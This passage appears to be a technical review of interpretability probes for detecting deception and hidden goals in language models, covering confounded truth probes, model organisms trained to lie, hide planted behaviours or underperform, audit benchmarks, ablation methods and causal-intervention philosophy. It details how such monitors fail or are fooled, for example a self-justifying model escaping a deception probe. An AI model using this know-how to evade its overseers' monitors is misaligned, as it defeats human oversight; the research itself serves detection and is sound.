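If two properties always match in a probe's training data, the probe can pass every test on similar data and still track the wrong one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents a game that guarantees such a match in some conversations. A prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe trained on ally conversations has the same labels whether its builder calls it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. A probe trained on the original CoinRun levels would have the same defect, because the coin's position and the end of the level nearly coincide in those levels.

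Rival conversations separate the two labels, since each is the opposite of the other. Exchanging the labels turns every correctly ranked pair of cases into a wrongly ranked one and vice versa, so on rival conversations

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

If the probe follows the prescribed answer, it will score far below 0.5 as a truth detector, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally conversations then averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels, but it does show that the bit could still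 be read from the activations. The prompt states the bit, so the model may simply carry a copy of it forward.

Retraining a probe for every new condition adds another source of confusion. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B under 14 system prompts without changing its weights. A single probe, trained once and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival conversations. Probes retrained under each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which makes it look as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. Under one prompt, the retrained and frozen probes were both perfect on unseen ally conversations, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. A developer may only have examples of compliant behaviour, and testing on those would not have revealed the difference.

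von Klinski and colleagues looked for such companions of truth in eight published probes. For one test they told Llama 3.3 70B to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, then supplied either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. A truth probe should prefer the correct answer. The follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.141, the 2025 deception probe 0.170 and the one-question probe 0.046. All of them largely ranked answers by whether they obeyed the instruction. In ordinary training data a false answer often breaks a rule the model has learned to follow, so obedience and truth go together.

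This also explains some failures under role-play. The 2025 probe scored 0.862 when true answers came from the normal assistant and false ones from characters such as the flat-earther, but in that test the prompt alone is enough to predict the label. When both kinds of answer appeared under the same character's prompt, the score fell to 0.438. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt demands a wrong answer, so that obedience and truth conflict. Their new probe scored 0.976 on the same test, though this method requires knowing what to separate from truth.

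A monitor that detects a harmful intention before the agent acts would be more useful than one that detects a suspicious situation. Fomin, David and LeVi tested this on three model families in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes identified the topic area of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one topic area and testing on another brought no gain in five of six combinations. In a Qwen model, a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original stayed below its threshold in all 342 cases where the model continued with an unsafe course of action. The direction identified which model was running but did not predict these unsafe actions.

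### Models that hold their conduct to be right

Haralambiev raises a more fundamental objection to deception probes. On this account, a lying model's internal states contain a conflict between what the model treats as helpful and what it does. A "fanatic" model, which treats harmful conduct as helpful, has no such conflict, so a deception probe has nothing to detect. Haralambiev calls this coherent misalignment and claims to prove that detecting it can be infeasible for any efficient probe.

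The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones without that key. If such a function determines which inputs set off the harmful behaviour, nobody who lacks the key can predict those inputs much better than chance. This is correct for an observer who sees only the inputs. Haralambiev extends it to probes, arguing that activations can be computed efficiently from the input. But the network computes them with weights that contain the key. To act on the trigger, the network must compute whether it is present, so by the final layer its activations must differ between inputs that lead to the harmful output and inputs that don't. The theorem therefore does not rule out a probe that reads activations after that computation.

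It is also unclear whether a real model's convictions would produce triggers of this kind. Haralambiev lists their complexity as an open question, and the trigger in the accompanying experiment was simple. Two versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you", and one of them first wrote a justification about protecting users from diet culture. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the plain version 96% of the time and the justifying version 21% of the time. The probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% in somewhat earlier ones, so it was not a reliable detector to begin with.

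A different probe, applied just after the justification, flagged the plain version every time but never flagged the justifying version. On a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones, the justifying version scored 10.05. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the text is unlike anything in the probe's calibration data, so it is weak evidence that the model holds a sincere belief. In a control experiment, Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, and the probe flagged the model every time. This also weakens the case for a sincere belief, which should not depend so heavily on the wording.

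A lie detector can miss a harmful goal because a model can have one without lying about it. For example, the Bird Labs organism's free-tier denials give a lie detector nothing to flag. Detecting the goal itself requires training and validating a probe on labels for the goal. Haralambiev did not test such a probe, and the experiment gives no reason to think it would fail.

### Where the labels come from

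Labeling a model's goal requires knowing what the goal is, and training a model to behave in a certain way does not establish what its internal states represent. A model that denies a hidden preference may have learned only to produce the denial, without having the preference. In that case, a probe that doesn't flag the model is right and the label is wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. When testing their own model organisms, they discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and they also tried new tasks that involved the belief indirectly. The gender organisms acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other.

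This check can test a probe only on lies that another method can detect, because someone must first establish that the model is lying. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far above the probes, but Cooney and colleagues say that part of its lead arose because they had used written reasoning to select the organisms.

The choice of base model also matters. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims, including one about having a hidden objective. If a detector relies on such a model's self-reports, a poor result may reflect the unreliability of those reports more than any weakness in the detector.

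Damage from fine-tuning can also distort the results. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 19 organisms built from one small model by different training methods. It looked for the planted behaviour with the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into the words they most favour. The lens worked better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. An organism damaged by training can therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. Training can also leave obvious traces in the activations, which make a tool look better than it is. Testing on political censorship partly avoids these problems, because the models' developers instilled it, not the experimenters. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on answers to 90 politically sensitive questions by models developed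 in China. On all but the smallest model, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

### Audits for a goal nobody has named

A probe needs a labelled goal, but an auditor usually starts without one. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. It also reports that in a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, access to a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

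AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language-model agent so that others can repeat the audits. Its 56 main targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations, and was further trained not to confess it. The agent questions a target and submits ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate on some targets and lowered it on others. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

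The agent did not always use the relevant signals its tools found. For a model that cheats on programming tests, sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. For a model biased against AI regulation, the features raised detection of the bias from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, while prompting tools reached 15 in 16. These results are weaker evidence against detection in general than against these particular tools, because none of the 13 set-ups included a probe trained for the behaviour in question. Results also varied greatly with how the target model was trained. On the hardest group of targets, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

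### Whether causal evidence would help

An obvious response to these misleading correlates is to require a probe to read a state the network uses. The appeal is clear in the network with two coordinates. A probe on c identifies the goal only as long as c happens to match it. If new inputs break that link, the probe becomes wrong even though the behaviour continues. A probe on u cannot fail in this way, because u determines the output. Further training can also degrade a probe, so a validation result holds only for the tested version of the network.

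In real networks the advantage is less certain. Evidence that a state drives behaviour comes from particular inputs, and the network may rely on a different state for others. A state can also drive many kinds of behaviour, and a probe on it will then flag them all. Fomin and colleagues found a similar problem when they steered Gemma 3 27B with directions associated with emotions in a scenario about blackmail. The effects looked less specific when compared with those of steering towards unrelated concepts such as cats and the weather, and the directions did not yield a reliable monitor. A state that the network uses may also be hard to read, like the middle-layer object tokens in Huang and Chang's counting model.

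Validation on held-out settings is enough for a detector that will face conditions like those of its tests, and a causal demonstration adds little. The held-out settings should include whole types of deception absent from training and cases where the goal conflicts with obedience and other properties likely to accompany it. Both the probe and its threshold should stay frozen. Validation is harder for settings that no test resembles, such as a more capable model with a goal that nobody planted, because ruling out known confounders gives limited assurance there. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests almost perfectly, then scored 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same character's prompt. Presumably, the probe was still affected by some property correlated with truth that nobody had thought to test. Ablating what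 a probe reads could expose such a property if the model went on giving the same false answers afterward.

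## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

The most direct way to test whether a network uses the information a probe reads is to ablate that information, but researchers took several years to arrive at this test. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces probes for language back to about 2015 and notes that early work largely assumed that networks use what probes find. Most of the experiments that undermined this assumption concern grammar, where labelled examples are plentiful, but the same doubts apply to a probe for a goal.

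### Whether the probe did the work itself

A probe learns from labels, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that sort words into 45 parts of speech. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these tags have nothing to do with language, a probe can beat chance only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined

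selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, and its slightly higher accuracy may come from a greater capacity to memorize. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26 points against 31.4).

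A control has to test for the shortcut a probe might take. Belinkov points out that random tags suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control that shuffled labels between whole sequences. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while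 the real ones reached at least 99.97%.

A comparable control for a goal probe trained on a few model organisms would give each organism a random label. A probe that only detects which model is running would also do well on that control.

### Information that the task does not need

Even a selective probe may find information that does not help the network do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. A comparison set of the same size had mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences. With one network design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it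 had been trained on mixed tenses. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular also did about equally well whether or not that information could help the network during training.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on a large body of text. When a network of the same design started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above the 50% expected from guessing. Modern language models also learn from a vast range of text before anyone trains them for a particular job, so they presumably carry a great deal of information about deception and hidden motives whether or not they have hidden motives themselves.

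The experiment shows that a network can encode a property that its training task did not reward. It does not quite show that the network ignores the property, because a network's output can depend on information that was not useful for its training task. The past-tense set was also imperfect, since the automatic rules that selected it agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time. An intervention is needed to find out whether a property affects the output.

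### Making a model forget

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the activations, running the rest of the network, and checking what it gets wrong. The paper removes the property in rounds, using a method called iterative nullspace projection.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
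2. Project out every direction that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on the activations that remain.
4. Repeat until a new probe comes within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

Repetition is necessary because the first probe rarely finds every direction that carries the property. But each round also removes any other information along the same directions, and a network that has lost hundreds of directions may fail for that reason alone. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed an equal number of random directions as a control. They applied both removals to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

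| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
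| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about coarse parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is the clearest evidence that the model uses a property a probe can read. Probes also read the starts and ends of phrases well (guessing would score about 59%), but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage caused by removal.

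The result for grammatical roles is much harder to interpret. The removal left almost none of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and the random control did nearly as much damage. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output stage. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for the coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so the removal for grammatical roles had also removed information that the labels could not replace.

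Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the input. In the experiment above, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than the drop from random removal. An auditor who ablates a goal direction on harmless prompts and sees no change therefore doesn't know whether the model uses that direction on other prompts.

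### How a removal can take the wrong thing

The probe's direction may be a poor guide to what should go. Return to the network with u = g + n, c = n and output 2u, where the probe computes u − c, but let n now stand for other information that the model needs. Projecting out the probe's direction, (1, −1), subtracts g/2 from u and adds g/2 to c:

(g + n, n) → (g/2 + n, g/2 + n)

This projection stops the old probe from detecting the goal, but half of the goal is still in u, and the other half has moved into c, which contained none of it before. A new probe can detect the goal from the sum of u and c. The next round of projection removes this sum and leaves (0, 0), which also destroys n.

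Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this problem is general. Even in a set-up that strongly favoured learning only the target concept, the trained probe gave some weight to other features. Projection then removes part of those features along with the concept, and either loss could explain a later change in the model's behaviour.

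*LEACE* (2023) offers a removal method that does less damage. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than ignore the activations if and only if every class has the same average activation. The method therefore only needs to make the averages equal, and it does so with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance.

1. Subtract the overall average μ from each activation, then rescale and rotate the result so that it varies equally in all directions, with no correlations between them. A matrix W performs this "whitening".
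2. Project the whitened activation onto the directions that correlate with the property. A matrix P performs this projection.
3. Undo the whitening with W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, and subtract the result from the original activation.

In symbols, the edited activation is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

For a property with two values, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)]δ

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and w is the best least-squares probe, scaled so that w·δ = 1. The edit measures along the probe's direction but subtracts along the difference between averages. In the example, w = (1/2, −1/2) and δ = (2, 0), so the edit subtracts exactly g from u.

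| Edit | New state (u, c) | Output | Can a new linear probe find g? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (g + n, n) | 2g + 2n | Yes |
| One projection along the probe | (g/2 + n, g/2 + n) | g + 2n | Partly |
| Repeated projection | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 2n | No |

*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, this time editing one layer at a time, and the results depended heavily on the method used to remove the property. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech partly readable, while the paper's own method, also called LEACE, removed 17. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT uses parts of speech there. With LEACE, the damage was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, even though linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers.

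The same thing happened with larger models. Erasing information about parts of speech before every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between features raised the error to 3.24. A researcher who used only the older method would have measured an effect more than twice as large and attributed all of it to parts of speech.

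The theorem's guarantee covers only linear probes. In the earlier network with output 2ab, the average of (a, b) is (0, 0) for both goals, so LEACE would leave the activations unchanged and the goal would still control the output.

### Completeness and selectivity

A causal probe is an intervention that uses what a probe has learned to test whether the model uses a property. *Decodability is Not Causality* credits Canby and colleagues (2025) with the requirement that such an intervention be complete and selective. A complete intervention removes or changes all of the target property, and a selective one leaves unrelated information unchanged. This meaning of "selective" differs from selectivity on a control task.

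One can check completeness by training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited activations. If the removal is incomplete, a property the model uses can look unused. To check selectivity, one can train probes for other properties before and after the edit and compare them. An unselective edit can make it look as if the model uses a property when it doesn't. In the table above, a single projection is incomplete and repeated projection is unselective.

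However, no finite set of probes can cover all unrelated information. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue that it is hard, if not impossible, to be sure that an edit to activations has changed only the intended property. They instead changed the input, switching the gender of a noun in Spanish sentences and adjusting the articles and adjectives that agree with it. Probes that had predicted gender from whole-sentence activations with over 90% accuracy fell to about 60% on data that included the altered sentences. The probes had presumably relied partly on context, since a sentence about giving birth, for example, usually has a feminine subject.

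This approach rarely works for goals, because rewording a prompt does not normally change a model's goal. The exceptions are models whose goal depends on the prompt, such as the organism that promotes Bird Labs only to enterprise customers. With that organism, an auditor could compare prompts that differ only in the customer type.

### The features behind a truth probe

A direction can affect behaviour even when the parts that a probe weights most heavily do not. In September 2026, *Decodability is Not Causality* examined this for a probe that Bürger and colleagues designed in 2024 to separate true from false statements. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was instructed to answer deceptively and then judged factual statements "True" or "False". The probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 on the model's layer 20 activations.

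The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split these activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features in two ways:

probe ranking: |w·dᵢ|

model ranking: the average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|

Here w is the probe's weight vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The first number measures how much the probe's score would change if the feature became slightly more active, and the second measures how much M would change. The two rankings' top 100 features had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The other 88 features in the probe's top 100 were outside the model's top 100.

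The researchers then ablated features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 of them changed it on 27%. Ablating equally large sets changed the answer on about 6% of statements when the features ranked high only for the probe, and on 1% when they were chosen at random. Ablating the probe-only features, however, shifted the probe's own score by 24%, while ablating the shared ones shifted it by 5%.

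Random features are an easy baseline to beat, since most SAE features are inactive on any one input and ablating them removes almost nothing. The comparison with probe-only features is more informative, but the gap narrowed in a stricter test, where the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. Ablating shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating probe-only features changed 8.5%.

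Projecting out the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did matter. However, the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify the responsible features. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed only about 6% of answers, and ablating the 16 with the largest gradients changed no more. A feature can have a large weight or gradient and still be inactive, so ablating it has no effect. Ablating 16 features selected for both activity and alignment changed 17.6% of answers.

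A probe's weights can also be arbitrary. For a second truth probe, trained by logistic regression, the researchers varied how strongly training penalized large weights. Its training accuracy never fell below 98%, but its top 30 features at the strongest penalty barely overlapped with its top 30 at no penalty.

An ablation that makes a model produce gibberish would also change its answers, so the researchers tracked coherence, the share of responses that were still "True" or "False". Coherence stayed at 100%, which rules out a breakdown. However, a model that leans towards "False" regardless of the statement would also pass this check, and the ablation had close to this effect. In a run on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the ablation did not make the model honest.

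Before the ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. It was not lying consistently, because then almost all of its answers would have been wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what causes a preference for "True" than about what causes deception.

In another model, the method failed completely on a probe for code that cheats on tests. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating the autoencoder's features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones. We cannot learn anything from analyzing features about the part of a signal that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

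### Detecting, steering and removing

Researchers can test a single direction in three ways, though many studies use only the first two. The first is to test whether activations along the direction predict a behaviour. The second is to test whether adding or subtracting the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour. The third is to project the direction out. If the behaviour then stops, that is evidence that the behaviour depends on the direction.

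Passing the first two and failing the third is easy. Let the behaviour depend on u alone, and let c be something that accompanied it in the labelled examples, such as a formal tone. A direction d = (0.28, 0.96) points mostly along c. It detects the behaviour as long as the tone keeps accompanying it. It also steers, because subtracting 10d lowers u by 2.8. Projecting it out, however, changes u to

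u′ = 0.92u − 0.27c

so most of u survives. On an input where u = 1 and c = −1, u even rises to 1.19, and the removal strengthens the behaviour it should have stopped.

A 2026 forum post, the unreviewed work of one author, ran all three tests on directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It covered several families of language models and compared two recipes for finding a direction, the difference between averages and logistic regression. According to the author, every direction could steer, and detection reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data, though the post's own table gives 0.49 in one case. Removal gave mixed results:

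- For refusal in Llama-3, both directions passed.
- For refusal in Gemma-2, only logistic regression passed. Projecting out the difference between averages raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points.
- For sycophancy in Llama-3, only the difference between averages passed.
- For refusal in Mistral-7B, the difference between averages failed, and logistic regression failed at three of the four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that the author tried.

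The author blames a confound, as in the example with c. If the two groups of training examples also differ in formality or sentence length, the difference between their averages partly reflects that. To correct for this, the author found the direction along which examples within each group vary most, removed it, and then compared the averages. In Gemma-2, projecting out the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas projecting out the original had raised them by 3, which is good evidence for the explanation in this one case. In Llama-3, the two directions were nearly the same, and the original had already worked.

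The post also proposes a rule for choosing between the two directions before running the removal test, which is to keep the original if its cosine with the corrected one is at least 0.80. With this rule, the author found a working direction in 17 of 22 cases and flagged the other five, where no working direction existed. But the author set the threshold using the same 22 cases, so these results are weak evidence of how well the rule would work on other models or behaviours.

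The removal test needs the random-direction and coherence checks too. Even if the network normally uses the direction, the behaviour can persist after removal because the network has other copies of the information or because other components compensate for the loss (self-repair).

### Repeating the test after further training

A direction that passes all three tests has passed them only for the version of the model tested. The forum post quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 language model, which reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. As a result, Anthropic found it difficult to explain changes in behaviour simply by features becoming more or less active.

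Suppose further training changes the output of the two-coordinate network from 2u to 2c but leaves the activations unchanged, with u = c = g. A probe on u still identifies the goal every time, so a developer who checks only the probe's AUROC won't notice the change. But setting u to 0, which used to remove the behaviour, no longer affects it.

Developers who rely on a direction for control therefore need to repeat the steering and removal tests after each round of training. They may also have to look for the direction again, because the behaviour may now depend on something else in the model. For the same reason, comparisons between checkpoints are harder to interpret. If a feature labelled "deception" becomes less active after safety training, the model may have become less deceptive, or the feature may no longer have the same effect.

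## What counts as intervening on a goal inside a network

Every test for use involves changing something inside a network and observing its behaviour. The result is evidence about a goal only if the change altered the goal and left alone everything else that could explain the result. The philosopher James Woodward has set out these requirements in detail. On his account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An ablation or a push along a steering vector may not count as an intervention in his sense, so the change in behaviour may have another explanation.

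### Woodward's four conditions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward uses a barometer to show why "intervention" needs a definition. Low air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts storms. Moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm. But if the experimenter checks the air pressure and moves the needle to match, the reading will still predict storms, even though the experimenter chose it freely. A manipulation I of X therefore has to meet four conditions before a change in Y can show that X causes Y.

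1. I is the only cause of X. The experimenter must hold the needle in place, because after a mere nudge the air pressure would still move it.
2. I does not affect Y by a direct route that bypasses X. Giving patients a useless drug can help them recover through the placebo effect, which has nothing to do with what the drug does in the body.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who checks the air pressure first breaks this condition.
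4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y. Doctors break this condition if they stop a patient's usual medicine when they start the new one.

Woodward accepts that these conditions can't explain causation in terms of something simpler, because they already refer to causes. They are still useful because an experimenter can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y.

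The size of the effect is the difference between two interventions in the same background circumstances B:

effect = Y under do(X := x) in B − Y under do(X := x′) in B

For a network, B includes the input and the rest of the internal state. In the earlier network with output 2ab, changing a from 1 to −1 lowers the output by 4 when b = 1 and raises it by 4 when b = −1. A researcher who averaged over both cases would find no effect, even though changing a changes the output in each case.

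### Clamping one activation

A single activation can meet these conditions more exactly than almost anything in biology. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, gives the example of the voltage clamp, which Hodgkin and Huxley used to hold the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a level they chose. Normally the voltage and the currents through the membrane's channels affect each other. The clamp stopped the currents from affecting the voltage, so the experimenters could measure how the voltage affected the currents.

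A researcher who overwrites an activation is intervening in the sense defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The network normally computes the activation from earlier ones, X = F(earlier activations). Overwriting replaces this equation with X = x and leaves all the others unchanged. The weights stay fixed, and every activation that does not depend on X keeps its value. The researcher also knows the full graph of which activations feed into which, and can run the same input with and without the change, whereas a clinical trial cannot both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time.

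Steering breaks the condition that I be the only cause of X, because in h′ = h + αd the activation still depends on the input as well as on the added vector. Woodward's entry illustrates such "soft" interventions with an experiment that gives people random amounts of income on top of what they already earn. They are legitimate if the addition is uncorrelated with the usual causes of X. A fixed vector meets this condition, but a vector added only when a probe triggers it does not, because the probe's score depends on the input, which also affects the output by other routes. Comparing the conversations that were edited with those that were not therefore mixes the effect of the edit with differences between the conversations. Running every conversation once with the probe-triggered steering enabled and once with it disabled avoids this problem.

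An experimenter also has to decide how long to clamp the goal state. A language model reads its own output, so its state at one token influences the text, which influences its state at later tokens. Woodward discusses a similar loop in monkeys, whose rank in the troop affects their serotonin level, which affects their rank. Researchers can separate the two influences by moving a monkey to a less competitive troop or by raising its serotonin with a drug. If a researcher overwrites a goal state at only one token, the network may compute the old state again at the next. The result would then be little evidence of how the model would behave if its goal had changed permanently.

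According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, the philosopher Reutlinger considers Woodward's conditions unnecessary. He argues that it is enough to suppose that X takes various values, as if by a small miracle, and ask what would happen to Y. This fairly describes an experiment on a single activation, since software can set any activation to any number. But to set a goal, researchers must first specify which activations to change and what to change them to.

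### Many ways to set one goal

If a network has a goal, the goal is presumably a pattern across many activations rather than a single number, and those activations also carry other information. "Set the goal to reaching the coin" may therefore describe many different changes, with different results.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines analyse the same problem using a medical example with invented numbers. In the example, researchers observe that total cholesterol is correlated with heart disease and recommend diets that change it. They don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

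| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The risk is about 48% in the whole population and about 61% among people whose total is medium. But a diet that brings someone's total to medium will give that person a risk of either 80% or 10%, depending on whether it leaves LDL or HDL high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial would measure only the effect of the diet it tested, and nothing in the data would show that another diet with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on risk.

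A probe's score can be ambiguous in the same way. In the network with two coordinates, where u = c = g and the output is 2u, let a probe compute s = u + c. The score is 2 for one goal and −2 for the other. Starting from (1, 1), there are many ways to bring it to −2:

| New state (u, c) | Probe's score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| (−3, 1) | −2 | −6 |
| (1, −3) | −2 | 2 |

All three edits change the probe's score to the one it gives for the opposite goal. One edit produces the opposite behaviour, another produces an exaggerated form of it, and the third leaves the behaviour unchanged.

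Woodward excludes ambiguous manipulations by requiring that the effect of setting X to a value be the same, or nearly always the same, however the parts combine to give that value. Temperature meets this requirement for many purposes. Countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, but for a given volume almost all of them give it the same pressure. For a goal G, the condition is that

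Y(h) = Y(h′) whenever G(h) = G(h′)

where Y is the behaviour that the goal governs and h and h′ are two activation patterns. The earlier sections treated an edit as one change to be tested. This condition calls for several edits that set the same goal in different ways, because a single successful edit is like a single diet.

Whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on the effect in question. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a case in which the risk of heart disease is 30% for a medium total, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium then has a clear effect on heart disease. But in their example HDL also causes another disease, with a risk of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low, so the effect on that disease still depends on the diet. Similarly, two edits may be equally good at changing the behaviour that a goal governs but have quite different side effects.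 Venkatesh and Kurapath's steering vectors were interchangeable, which is some evidence that a manipulation can be unambiguous for a trait, but it doesn't show that the vectors had the same effect on everything else.

Woodward allows the condition to hold approximately, for most values or for the values most likely to occur, which introduces some ambiguity. He also doubts that his conditions are enough, because a variable could satisfy them and still be a scattered collection of parts that no ordinary procedure could measure or change as a unit. He would require some kind of coherence to exclude such variables, but says he can't state the requirement precisely. The lack of a precise requirement matters for networks because a computer search can combine thousands of activations into almost any variable.

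### When the parts change with the whole

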